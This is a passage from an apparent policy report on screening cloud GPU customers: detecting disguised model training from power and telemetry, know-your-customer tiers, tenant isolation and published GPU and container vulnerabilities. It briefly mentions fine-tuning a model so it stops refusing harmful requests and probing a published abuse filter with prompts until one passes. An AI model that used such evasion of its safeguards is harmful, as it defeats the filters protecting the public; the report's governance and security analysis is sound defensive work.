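Even at those low error rates, an operator that used the program to look for rare cases would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10,000 customers declare that they are not training, and 100 of them are lying. The program would flag 99 of the liars along with 303 honest customers, so about three out of four flags would be wrong. Watching each job for hours would remove some of these errors, but it would not help an honest customer whose program looks like training all the time. Rahman and Tajdari's program gives a probability, so an operator could require more certainty before flagging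 anyone, but it would then miss more of the liars.

When Rahman and Tajdari trained the program on eight models of GPU and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy was above 99% whichever model they left out. This result may not carry over to a commercial cluster, though. They ran all the jobs themselves, on at most eight GPUs at once, a weakness that Heim and colleagues also saw in earlier work. They also assume that a tenant controls its own programs but not the operating system, which is true of someone who submits jobs to a university scheduler but not of a customer who rents whole machines and could interfere with the readings.

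Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 instead of using the chip's own readings. They sampled the current ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. Their 930 traces cover 17 openly available language models, each during both training and inference, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI.

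Their program sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. More than half the traces were of training, so a program that always guessed "training" would have been about 55% accurate. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore also report an F1 score of 0.955 out of 1, averaged equally over the three types of work. F1 penalises both false alarms and misses. The clearest sign of training was the update to the weights, when the chip is mostly waiting for its memory and its power draw dips.

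Gargiulo and Kulp were thinking of an inspector who distrusts the company that runs the machines. The inspector would need physical access to the hardware and probably somebody on site all the time. The operator of a shared cluster already has both, so it could install probes more easily, but it would need a great many of them. It is also unclear whether the program would work on another model of chip, since Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one.

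Probes this sensitive could also threaten customers' privacy. Gargiulo and Kulp mention that other researchers have used physical measurements to recover the design and weights of neural networks and to reconstruct users' text. An operator that installed probes to avoid reading its customers' data might gain another way to read it. Rahman and Tajdari take much coarser readings, once a second, and describe their method as preserving privacy.

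*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a meter further away, which measures the power of a whole facility. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the facility's power consumption rises and falls at the same rate. This rate drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting the pattern.

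Their program looks for a rhythm that changes slowly. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and calculates, for every frequency in each frame, a score *L* for how far that frequency stands out from the others. It then searches for the path through the frames with the highest value of

*V* = (sum of *L* along the path − number of frequency steps the path takes) ÷ 36.

A path may therefore follow a drifting rhythm, but it loses a point for each step it moves up or down. A path through random noise has to jump around to collect high scores, and the penalties cancel them out. The program reports training if *V* exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that inference would cross it 1% of the time.

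The program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even when the rhythm drifted widely. A standard fixed-frequency test detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. These results come from simulations, and the weakest part is the simulated power use of inference, which Kimpson and colleagues constructed and have not compared with real measurements.

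The simulation also differs from a shared cluster in that one large job accounts for 90% of the AI computing power behind the meter. If hundreds of tenants shared a building, the operator could learn from the meter at most that some very large customer was probably training a model. Meters on individual racks would narrow this down, but only if each rack served a single tenant.

### Customers who try to hide

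All three teams also tested their programs on training deliberately disguised as other work. Rahman and Tajdari's program averaged 95.2% accuracy on most disguises that were new to it, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest. Gargiulo and Kulp's program caught at least 99% of cases for three unfamiliar disguises and 48% to 88% for a fourth, and an additional rule raised that last figure to 98% or more. The most effective disguise against Kimpson and colleagues' program hid up to 73% of five-minute stretches of training. Over a whole day of monitoring, the program still caught at least 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

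An operator has a good chance of detecting a customer who trains for days and has to keep up a disguise throughout, but a much worse chance of detecting a disguised short job. These detection rates may also be optimistic, because in each case the same people designed the disguise and the detector. A customer with plenty of money and a strong motive might think of a disguise they did not.

### What a flag can justify

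Even if the program is right that the customer is training a model, the operator does not know what the model is for. A hospital might train a model to summarise patients' records, and a criminal might train the same model to stop refusing harmful requests. Both could use the same GPUs and software for the same number of hours, and the operator could not tell them apart from the telemetry.

Sometimes an operator can't be sure even what type of computation a customer is running. Kimpson and colleagues caution that their method detects a regular rhythm, which ordinary programs with a repeating cycle can also produce. The hardware can produce one too. They measured a single NVIDIA A100 and found that the chip's power management caused a slow oscillation whenever the load varied.

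Cryptocurrency mining comes closest to an exception, because an operator can forbid the computation itself. Rahman and Tajdari's program only separates training from everything else, but a similar one could look for mining. If Charles Parks's providers had found mining on machines that he said were for teaching 10,000 students, they would have known he was lying without reading any of his data.

For most other misuse, telemetry can at most give an operator a reason to question the customer. Heim and colleagues compare this to a bank querying a suspicious transaction. The comparison is fair, but a bank can hold the payment until it is satisfied, and an operator's questions have little effect unless it is willing to do something similar. Parks's providers questioned him and still approved him for higher levels of service.

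The operator would probably never question the scammer. Eight GPUs are far too few to appear on a list of configurations that could train an advanced model, so the process that Heim and colleagues describe would not flag this customer. If the operator asked anyway, the scammer could truthfully say that the machines were retraining a language model and using it to write emails, and every measurement would be consistent with that answer. The operator would most likely learn of the scam when a bank or the police traced one of the emails to an internet address on its cluster and asked who had been renting the machine that day.

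## How could an operator sort its customers by risk?

An operator that cannot tell a hospital from a criminal by monitoring their GPU use has to rely more on information about the customers themselves. It can ask who they are and check how they pay, where they sign in and what they want to rent, each of which predicts something different.

### What each criterion predicts

A verified identity mainly predicts whether anyone could find the customer afterwards. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggests that a thorough check of a company would cover its proof of incorporation, tax number, directors and board. It would also cover each beneficial owner's name, date of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number. Beneficial owners are the people who control a company, and under the US Treasury definition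 that the paper uses, they include anyone who owns at least 25% of it. Ownership matters because one person can open accounts through several companies, as Charles Parks did. His companies existed, so checking their names alone would have found nothing wrong, but checking their owners would have led to him each time. Identity is a much weaker guide to what a customer intends, since someone planning a first fraud has a clean record.

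A customer's location determines which laws apply to it and whether a court could reach it. But location is a poor guide to intentions, and a dishonest customer can fake it. The laboratories that Anthropic accused of copying Claude used resellers to get around its ban on Chinese customers.

Payment history and account age predict whether a customer will pay. *Free trial abuse*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, lists warning signs such as a prepaid card, a card from a different country than the sign-in address, or one card that several new accounts use in quick succession. These signs help against freejacking, Computer Weekly's term for mining cryptocurrency on free trials. They are almost no help against a scammer who pays on time, and a thief who steals an old account also gets its good history.

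A declared purpose predicts what honest customers will do, but dishonest ones can write whatever they like.

The amount of compute a customer uses predicts whether it could train one of the most advanced models, and is the hardest criterion to fake. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how an operator would add up all of a customer's jobs over a reporting period and check the total against the hours it billed. But customers who use little compute can still misuse it, as most of the documented cases show.

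The more capable the model a customer requests, the more harm a single request could do. A model that can find unknown software flaws could be dangerous even to the first target a customer attacks with it. The operator of a managed model service always knows which model a customer is using, but an operator that rents out raw compute usually doesn't. It can't judge the risk by the size of the rental instead, because some fairly simple models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons, as Egan and Heim point out.

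An operator needs information about both the customer (identity, location and payment history) and the request (purpose, compute and model), because a reputable laboratory may want to run a dangerous test and a stranger may want one GPU to learn programming.

### How banks do it

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets international standards against money laundering. Its recommendations, FATF (2012), which it has updated regularly since, require banks to carry out four checks. In the version of February 2025, a bank must:

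1. identify the customer and verify the identity from reliable, independent sources;
2. identify the beneficial owners and understand who controls the customer;
3. understand the purpose of the account;
4. keep checking that transactions fit what it knows about the customer's business and, where necessary, the source of its money.

Banks must apply all four to every customer but decide how far to take each one according to the risk. In practice, this risk-based approach produces three levels of checks: simplified, standard and enhanced. A pensioner opening a small savings account might only have to show a passport. A company owned by three others in different countries might have to explain where its money came from.

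Banks automatically apply enhanced checks to some customers. If a customer is a senior foreign politician or a close relative of one, the bank must get a senior manager's approval, find out where the customer's wealth came from and monitor the account more closely. An operator could borrow this rule for customers such as foreign intelligence agencies, so that a named executive has to approve the contract and answer for it later.

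A bank that cannot complete the checks must refuse the account or close it, and consider reporting the customer. It must keep its records for at least five years after the relationship ends. If it suspects that money comes from crime, it must report this to a government unit and may not tell the customer about the report.

Operators would have trouble copying the fourth check. A bank sees the payments it is worried about, including the amount, sender and recipient, but an operator that rents out bare machines rarely sees the misuse itself.

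Banks also work under laws with penalties, but they were still slow to comply. Egan and Heim recount that few US banks followed the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Reports increased sharply after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. An operator that sorts its customers voluntarily has less reason to be thorough than those banks had, especially when a doubtful customer is profitable.

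### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim propose that the US government require companies that sell large amounts of computing power to run know-your-customer checks. The scheme would cover operators with enough AI chips to take a customer over a set threshold, and the customers who cross it. They leave open whether to include technology companies that train models on their own machines. For everyone else who rents infrastructure, they suggest combining the scheme with a light identity check that the US government had already planned.

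They define the threshold in total FLOP, initially set at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which they estimate took about $50 million of computing. Only a handful of models had used that much at the time. Two months later, Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, supported the threshold of 10^26 operations from an executive order that President Trump has since revoked. They calculated that renting the computing for a run of that size would cost at least $350 million.

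The threshold would have to change over time. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If society gets better at coping with such models, the government could raise it.

An operator would add up each customer's chip-hours, as it already does for billing, and would get a warning when the customer reached 50% and then 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few customers to reach the threshold unexpectedly, because customers will tend to be either far below or far above it. According to Heim and Egan, anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips in 2023 usually had to negotiate with the operator anyway.

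The operator would have three main duties:

- **Checking.** It would verify the customer's identity and owners, ask for an outline of the purpose, and look into any other firms to which the customer planned to sublet the machines. It would look again if the customer's use grew beyond the stated project or did not match it.
- **Recording.** It would keep records of whom it had given above-threshold compute and whom it had refused.
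- **Reporting.** It would report customers that fit a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The profile might include companies on sanctions or export-control lists, companies with unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern, and requests for far more computing than the best current models need.

The government could then order the operator to pause or end the customer's access. None of this requires the operator to read a customer's code or data.

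Egan and Heim want to use these checks to find out who is training the largest models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes the more drastic step of including them in a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent anyone from training a model above a certain size. One of its authors is from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for such a pause.

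Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme would miss misuse that needs little computing. They argue that a threshold low enough to cover all AI models would produce too much information to be useful and would burden the whole industry. Their scheme therefore defines only the top tier, and an operator that also wants to deal with scams and stolen accounts has to design the lower tiers itself.

### An illustrative set of tiers

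The table below is an invented example of how the pieces might fit together. It doesn't reproduce any operator's policy or any law, and the numbers are arbitrary.

| Tier | Checks | What the customer may use | Separation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Email address, phone number, and a payment method that no other account uses | One GPU, paid for in advance; basic models with normal filters; no outgoing email | Shared machines, away from customers with sensitive data | Automatic checks for mining and for links between accounts |
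| Standard | Identity of the person, or of the company and its owners; a short statement of purpose | Up to 64 GPUs; general models with normal filters; outgoing email on request | Own virtual machines, with GPU memory cleared between customers | Bills, network traffic and outside complaints; abuse monitoring on managed models |
| Approved project | Standard checks, evidence of the purpose, and a named person responsible | What the project needs, such as a restricted model, looser filters or more GPUs | Whole servers; connections only to addresses that the project needs | Stored requests where possible; a review every six months |
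| Very large training run | Full checks on ownership, funding, purpose and subletting | Thousands of connected GPUs for the declared run | A dedicated cluster | Running total of FLOP, with warnings at 50% and 80% of any legal threshold; telemetry compared with the declaration |

Most customers would be in the standard tier and would never speak to anyone at the operator. Approval in the third tier would cover one project and expire when that project ends, so even a company with a good reputation could not use an old approval for something new. Customers in the upper tiers would also need stronger sign-in.

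As in any such scheme, the limits on what a customer may use are the main protection against misuse. The measures in the separation column do little to prevent it, except for the rule about which addresses an approved project can contact.

An operator could apply nearly all of this through account settings. It should avoid giving each tier its own fixed block of GPUs, because that tends to leave some of them idle.

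### Three customers

**A start-up training a medical model.** Twelve people want 64 GPUs for three weeks to train a model that summarises patients' records. If each GPU has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second and achieves 40% of it, the run comes to

64 × 10^15 × (1.8 × 10^6 seconds) × 0.4 ≈ 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP,

which is less than a two-thousandth of 10^26. The operator checks the company's registration and owners, asks for its purpose and puts it in the standard tier.

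The founders are more worried about other tenants than the operator is about them, because a leak of patients' records could ruin the company. They would do well to pay for whole servers, since the right amount of separation depends on how much a customer could lose. Their tier does not require whole servers because it is based on what a customer could do to others.

Suppose the start-up's next model designs new drug molecules instead. It might use the same number of GPUs, but a model that can search for medicines may also be able to search for poisons. The operator would learn about the change only if it asked, and it would then have good reason to treat the work as an approved project.

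Companies pay a security firm to find weaknesses in their systems before criminals do. The firm wants just eight GPUs, but it also wants a model that is very good at finding software flaws and has looser filters. An operator that sorted customers by compute alone would give the firm little scrutiny, even though criminals could do serious damage with that model.

The firm belongs in the approved tier. It shows the operator contracts in which its clients agree to be tested, and the operator lets the firm's programs contact only those clients' addresses. This restriction also limits the damage if someone steals an employee's password. Some risk remains, because a dishonest employee could use the model to find a flaw in a widely used program and then launch an attack from a computer elsewhere.

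The declaration also makes the monitoring more useful. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that operators might detect some misuse from unusual patterns of inference, such as a customer using a great deal of it to look for vulnerabilities in code. The security firm's daily work would show the same pattern as a criminal's search for vulnerabilities. If the operator already knows about the firm's contracts, it can focus on customers who haven't explained their use.

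Someone might sign up with a free email address and a prepaid card. They could be a student who can't get a credit card, or a cryptomining gang opening thousands of accounts in one night. The operator can put the account in a trial tier without deciding which. There, the customer pays in advance for one GPU, so there can be no unpaid bill, and can move up by proving their identity. A more lenient operator could also accept a letter from a university or a few months of ordinary use instead of proof of identity.

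A scammer might be willing to prove their identity, which would put them in the standard tier with eight GPUs. Their main obstacle would then be having to ask for outgoing email, and they could avoid that by sending the messages through another company's mail service. The tiers would make the scam slower and riskier and leave the police with a name, but they would not reliably stop it.

### Why most flags will be wrong

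Any system of tiers needs a way to decide which customers deserve a closer look. Heim and Egan say a good indicator must be sensitive, meaning it catches the cases of concern, and specific, meaning it does not flag other customers. Malicious customers are probably rare, so false alarms are as much of a problem here as in the search for hidden training.

Suppose an operator has 100,000 customers, of whom 20 are malicious. It has a screen that catches 90% of malicious customers and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. The screen will flag

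- 0.90 × 20 = 18 malicious customers, and
- 0.01 × 99,980 ≈ 1,000 honest ones.

Only 18 of about 1,018 flags are right, or 1.8%. In general, if a share *p* of customers is malicious, and the screen catches a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of flags that are right is

*ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The screen is still useful, because a flagged customer is almost 90 times as likely to be malicious as a customer picked at random. But if the operator refused everyone the screen flagged, it would turn away about 55 honest customers for each malicious one, and two malicious customers would remain. For half of the flagged customers to be malicious, the screen would have to flag no more than about one honest customer in 5,500.

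Asking questions takes much less work. If an employee spends half an hour on each flagged customer, the whole list takes about 510 hours, or roughly three months of one person's work. Suppose these questions also identify 90% of the malicious customers on the list and wrongly implicate 1% of the honest ones. The operator would then still suspect about 16 malicious customers and 10 honest ones, so more than 60% of its suspicions would be right.

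A second check only works if it uses different evidence from the first. If the screen flagged a student for using a prepaid card, a letter from the university might clear the student, but asking about the card again will not.

**A flag should therefore lead to questions or lower limits before it leads to refusal.** Lower limits are useful because the operator can apply them at once and reverse them later. A customer with 64 GPUs could keep eight until it answers the operator's questions. If it doesn't reply, or its answers are plainly false, the operator has a better reason to refuse it than the flag alone. Banks follow a similar order, since FATF requires them to turn a customer away when the bank can't complete its checks.

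Asking questions may also prompt a criminal to move elsewhere or destroy evidence, which is presumably why banks must keep their reports secret. If an operator has strong evidence of a serious crime, it should probably talk to the police before it talks to the customer. It also shouldn't wait for answers when somebody is clearly using a stolen key, or when the law forbids it to serve the customer.

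The figure of 20 malicious customers is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. With 200 malicious customers, about 15% of flagged customers would be malicious. The share of abusers may be far higher on free trials. If 200 of every 1,000 new trial accounts belonged to miners, the same screen would flag 180 miners and eight honest people. The operator could then reasonably block flagged accounts automatically and allow appeals.

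This is also why a screen's claimed accuracy means little without the base rate, the share of customers who are malicious. Stripe advertises that its fraud tool predicts abuse of free trials with 90% accuracy. If 5% of trials were abusive, a program that never flagged anyone would be right 95% of the time.

### The objection that honest people will be shut out

Small firms, independent researchers and people from certain countries are the most likely to fail a check they should pass. A researcher working alone may lack the lawyers and long payment history that a big company has.

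Identity checks are one reason, though not the only one, that about 1.4 billion people have no bank account. Concern about this led FATF to change its standards. FATF (2025) now requires countries to allow and encourage simplified checks where the risk is lower. It also tells supervisors to look out for banks whose checks go further than the risk justifies, and it no longer treats customers whom a bank never meets in person as a higher risk if the bank has taken suitable precautions. An operator could likewise keep the checks for its lower tiers light, accept several kinds of evidence, and count turning away an honest customer as a mistake.

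Egan and Heim instead answer that their threshold is so high that only rich companies would face the full checks. They make the same argument about cost. US banks and other financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022, but they have to check every customer, whereas the compute scheme would affect very few. This is a good defence of their scheme, but it doesn't help an operator that wants to catch ordinary scams, because that operator has to check customers who rent very little. That operator's best answer is that most companies already have the necessary documents because they have given them to a bank.

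Sorting by country is harder to defend. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 customers have ties to a country that the operator distrusts, and malicious customers are twice as common among them as among the rest. The 5,000 would include about two of the 20 malicious customers. A rule that refused the whole group would exclude about 4,998 honest customers and leave about 18 malicious ones on the cluster. It might also miss the two, who have more reason than the others to hide where they are.

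Heim and Egan also oppose refusing above-threshold compute to whole countries, mainly because customers would go to operators with fewer rules, and because a US operator can cut off access later if a danger appears. Yet one factor in Egan and Heim's high-risk profile is whether a company's directors are currently affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern. On a public research cluster, where scientists collaborate across borders, a similar rule could flag a lot of ordinary academic work. An operator has to consider location where export controls or sanctions require it, but otherwise it would do better to look at what the customer is asking for.

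The checks also require people to hand over passports and home addresses. This requirement is part of a wider privacy dispute that followed a US proposal for such checks in 2024.

### The objection that nobody can check a purpose

Egan and Heim concede that operators can collect statements of purpose but will often struggle to verify them, because they promise their customers privacy.

Some purposes are still easy to check from outside. The security firm can show its clients' contracts, while Parks could not have proved that the 10,000 students existed. An operator can check other purposes against the order. Heim and Egan note that training a large model requires many closely connected chips, while a service that answers the public can run on smaller groups of chips in different places. If a customer says it will run a chatbot but insists on thousands of tightly connected GPUs, the operator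 has reason to ask why.

The operator can also use the stated purpose to set limits without deciding whether it believes the customer. A customer that says it needs machines to analyse weather data has no obvious need to send email, so the operator can leave email switched off. If the customer lied and does want to send email, it then has to ask for access and give another reason.

A scammer could avoid all this by claiming a purpose that resembles the crime, such as writing marketing emails for a travel company. The operator could ask for the company's website and for proof that the recipients had agreed to get the emails. Both are easy enough to forge, but the scammer would have to forge them again under a new name each time the operator closed an account.

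## How are customers kept apart on shared hardware, and how well does it hold?

If an operator puts trial customers on shared machines and gives its largest customers their own clusters, it needs to know how much protection each arrangement provides and what it costs. Isolation mainly protects other tenants, since a customer can harm outsiders however well it is isolated. But stronger isolation also makes a dishonest customer easier to trace and cut off.

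Operators divide a server between customers in two main ways. A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it on the server's own operating system, which all the containers share, so an attacker who breaks out of one reaches the system that every customer on the server depends on. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, so an attacker who takes one over still has to get past the hypervisor, the program that keeps virtual machines apart.

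Many GPU clusters use containers because they start quickly and waste little. Kubernetes, the most common program for managing containers, decides which server each one runs on. Google Cloud, whose engineers created Kubernetes, warns that Kubernetes cannot guarantee perfectly secure isolation between tenants.

### From a shared chip to a separate cluster

| Arrangement | What the tenant has to itself | What it still shares |
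|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Turns on the GPU | The GPU's memory, its driver, the server and the network |
| GPU partitioned in hardware | Part of the GPU's processors, cache and memory | The rest of the chip, the server and usually the driver |
| Whole GPU | The chip | The server and perhaps the links between its GPUs |
| Whole server | The machine, while the rental lasts | The network, storage and control software |
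| Separate cluster | Servers, network and storage | The operator's management software and staff |

With time-slicing, several programs take turns on one GPU. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that this gives them no memory or fault isolation, so one program's crash may bring down the others.

NVIDIA's *How to Run Isolated Tenant Kubernetes Clusters on Shared GPU Infrastructure* describes three teams sharing one GPU with 48 GB of memory, each allotted a third of it. Each team appears to have a complete cluster, where it can have an administrator's powers and sees only its own programs. But the scheduler does not enforce the memory limits, so if one team took 30 GB instead of 16, the other two would run short. NVIDIA recommends this setup for trusted teams inside a company and separate servers for tenants that do not trust each other.

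Even well-behaved tenants interfere with each other when they share a chip this closely. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how operators run language models, describes how tenants compete for memory connections, caches and power, which makes response times unpredictable. A faulty part of the chip can also corrupt several tenants' results without an error message.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) divides one chip into up to seven instances. Each has its own processors and cache, and NVIDIA says each also has its own path through the memory system, so a heavy job on one instance should not slow the others. NVIDIA tells cloud companies that MIG ensures one client cannot affect another's work.

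Google Cloud is more cautious, warning in its ranking of sharing methods that information may leak between MIG instances through side channels (indirect signals such as timing). It also warns that a flaw in the driver, the software through which programs use the GPU, could give a tenant control of the server's operating system. Red Hat, which sells software for running clusters, notes that MIG instances share one driver. The method it describes for AMD's Instinct chips separates the drivers more completely but slows the work more.

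*PAGE404* (2026) claims to have broken the isolation between tenants that each have their own MIG instance inside a container, using an attack that needs no administrator privileges. The paper dates from October 2026, so operators have had little time to test the claim, but Google Cloud had already described this arrangement as imperfect.

A tenant with a whole GPU doesn't share the chip with anyone. If the operator assigns the GPU to a virtual machine, the server's hardware also prevents the GPU from reaching other virtual machines' memory. However, fast links usually connect the GPUs in a server. Red Hat points out that these links let GPUs exchange data by default, so if two tenants each rent four of a server's eight GPUs, the operator has to divide the links as well as the chips.

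Google Cloud recommends giving each untrusted workload its own node (a server, which may be a virtual machine), because any break-in then stays within that node. This can force customers to rent more than they need. If servers have eight GPUs each, a customer who needs ten must rent sixteen. When a customer returns a machine, the operator should also check its firmware, the low-level software stored in its components, since a customer with full control might have altered it.

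The strongest arrangement in the table is a separate cluster. NVIDIA recommends it for outside organisations that use Run:ai, its software for managing GPU clusters, while trusted departments can share one cluster. The outside organisations share no servers, network or storage, but the operator has to set up that separation because Run:ai does not. Every tenant still depends on the central software the operator uses to manage all the clusters, so someone who stole an administrator's password for it could harm all of them.

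### Networks and storage

A large cluster may have three kinds of network that need dividing, and two of them start out open.

The ordinary network uses Ethernet, as office networks do. Operators give each tenant a virtual network on the same cables and switches, so that one tenant's servers cannot address another's. Virtual networks do not separate two tenants inside the same server. Juniper, which makes network equipment, warns that one setting may appear to stop GPUs in a server from communicating, but it only stops them from relaying each other's traffic to other servers.

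Many training clusters instead connect their servers with InfiniBand, a faster kind of network. Operators separate customers on it with partition keys, which are numbers assigned to each connection, and two servers can exchange data only if their keys match. NVIDIA states that its management software by default puts every server's connection into the same partition with full membership, so the network has no barriers between servers unless the operator changes this setting.

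NVLink, NVIDIA's fastest direct connection between GPUs, works within a server and, in some newer systems, across several servers. According to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, the default partition lets all the GPUs in a group communicate. An administrator can divide the group so that each link serves only one tenant, but NVIDIA warns that changing the partitions disrupts running work and advises operators to pause users' jobs first. An operator that moves GPUs between tiers every hour could not change the partitions each time.

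NVIDIA also cautions that NVLink partitions do not isolate other networks or storage, and that many operators may not need them because the scheduler's own isolation is often sufficient. The scheduler's isolation is plausibly enough when the users are colleagues, but an operator serving strangers should want a barrier that still works when the scheduler is misconfigured.

Storage is a problem because every server in a typical cluster can reach the same files. Some shared file systems accept whatever user ID a server sends with its request. This is safe while the operator controls the server, but a customer who rents the whole machine can make it send any user's ID. Moving a customer to a whole server can therefore improve the separation of GPUs while weakening the separation of files. The operator can prevent this by giving each customer a storage volume that other customers' servers cannot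 reach over the network.

### The software that assigns the work

Kubernetes lets an operator label programs and set rules for which labels each server accepts, for example to keep other tenants off the servers that handle billing. Google Cloud warns that a malicious user can get around such a rule by putting the right label on their own program. The operator therefore also needs an admission controller, software that checks each request against the operator's policies and rejects forbidden ones before anything runs.

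A risk tier is often just a label in the operator's software, so trial customers who can edit the label can move themselves into a more trusted tier.

Red Hat says that most production failures on shared GPUs come from mismatches between barriers, such as a scheduler that ignores how the operator divided the links between GPUs. It gives no figures, and it sells software meant to prevent these failures. The claim is still reasonable, since an operator has to set up each barrier separately.

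Two tenants using containers on one server normally share its GPU driver, so an update that one needs may break the other's program. An operator that delays a security update to avoid this leaves both exposed to the flaw it would fix.

### Clearing memory between tenants

Linux, the operating system on most servers, fills memory with zeros before giving it to a program, so the program cannot read what the last one left there. GPUs generally lack this safeguard, so an operator has to restart or delete the virtual machine between jobs whose owners do not trust each other.

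Clearing a server takes up a larger share of its time when jobs are shorter. If clearing takes ten minutes, a server rented for a day loses less than 1% of its time, but one that runs only ten-minute jobs spends half its time being cleared.

A managed model service switches between customers too quickly to restart the hardware each time. It is protected instead by the fact that customers send text and do not run their own programs on the chip. It loses this protection if it also accepts customers' own code.

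*LeftoverLocals* (January 2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, showed that on some GPUs one user's program could read data that another's had left in a small working memory on the chip. While a chatbot answered a single question on one of AMD's consumer cards, about 181 MB leaked, enough to reconstruct the answer accurately. According to CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, Trail of Bits found the problem on chips from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm but did not observe it on NVIDIA's.

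AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* confirms that the flaw also affected its data-centre chips. AMD rated it medium severity and created a protective mode that stops programs from running side by side and clears part of the chip's memory between them. It began releasing fixes in May 2024, but the full fix for one data-centre chip, the MI210, needed a firmware update from June 2025. Administrators have to turn the mode on themselves, and AMD expects it to slow down GPUs that several programs would otherwise use at once. An operator that shares these chips between unrelated customers therefore has to give up some of the benefit of sharing to do it safely.

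### Flaws in the container software

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to a server's GPUs. If its security fails, a tenant may reach the server itself and every other tenant's container on it.

This became a danger in autumn 2024 with CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) warned on 3 October that an attacker could escape a container, reach the server's files, and steal or alter data. It advised users of version 1.16.1 or earlier to update immediately. Two days earlier, AWS's *Issue with NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2024-0132, CVE-2024-0133)* (2024) had told customers of its container service to switch to machine images with the corrected version, 1.16.2. The customers had to act because an operator that rents out machines does not control the software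 on them.

In July 2025 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23266, the flaw that could have given one customer control of a whole server. CERT-Renater, the French academic network's security team, passed on NVIDIA's notice in *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), which rates the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10. AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* (2025) also rated it critical. NVIDIA told operators to install version 1.17.8 of the toolkit, or to turn off an optional component if they could not update. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz had won $30,000 for demonstrating the flaw at a hacking competition in Berlin earlier that year.

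In July 2026, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260 NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2026) recorded another vulnerability in the toolkit, which might have let an attacker run code with higher privileges and tamper with data. It lists 1.19.1 as the corrected version.

With three such flaws in under two years, operators should expect more. SC Media quotes Wiz's advice that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and that operators should add at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization. If each tenant has its own virtual machine or server, an attacker who breaks out of a container reaches only their own data. If 20 tenants share a server with only containers separating them, all of them are exposed until the operator installs the update.

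Some problems are in the chips, where an update may not help. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports that researchers at the University of Toronto used an ordinary program to take control of computers with any of four NVIDIA workstation cards. The error correction NVIDIA had recommended against earlier attacks of this kind reduced the problem but did not stop it. The researchers told NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and AWS in spring 2026 and published in August, when there was still no patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise* reported that an earlier attack from the same university could expose other programs' data and the weights of language models.

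These workstation cards use a different type of memory from the H100 and similar data-centre chips, so the results don't show that large training clusters have the same weakness. Operators that rent out workstation cards should avoid sharing a card, or its server, between unrelated customers.

### Confidential computing

All these arrangements require the customer to trust the operator, whose staff control the underlying software. A hospital or an AI developer might be unwilling to do that, or the law might forbid it. Confidential computing addresses this by keeping data encrypted in memory while the customer's program is using it, with keys that the operator's software cannot read.

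It also lets the customer check what software is running on the chip before sending any data. The customer asks the chip for a signed report of that software, and sends the key that unlocks its data or model only if the report matches what it expects. If somebody has tampered with the software, the report will not match.

AMD and Intel build confidential computing into their processors, and NVIDIA builds it into its GPUs. NVIDIA claims that its Hopper and Blackwell chips can combine it with MIG, which would protect even tenants sharing one GPU. *LLMs in Cloud* cautions that encrypting memory noticeably reduces speed and makes it harder for programs to share memory efficiently.

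**Confidential computing shields a tenant from its neighbours and from the operator alike.** An honest customer and a criminal get the same protection.

Operators that rent out raw compute lose less from confidential computing than it might seem, because they already promise not to look at customers' data. A scammer who runs a downloaded model gains little from hiding text that nobody was reading. Confidential computing matters more when police bring a warrant after a complaint. Normally, the operator could copy the scammer's disks and perhaps the contents of the server's memory. With confidential computing, the memory copy would be unreadable, and the scammer could encrypt the disks with a key the operator never had. The operator would still have the bills and the addresses the machines contacted, and could still switch the machines off.

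A managed model service would lose more by sealing its model so that even its own staff could not see customers' requests. The operator can normally read them, and Microsoft and Anthropic used that evidence to find misuse.

One compromise is to run the abuse filter inside the sealed environment and let it send the operator only the requests it flags. But customers can verify the software only if they or someone they trust knows what it does. If the operator published the filter, a criminal could test prompts against it on their own computer until one got through. An independent auditor could inspect the filter privately and vouch for it, though customers would then have to trust the auditor.

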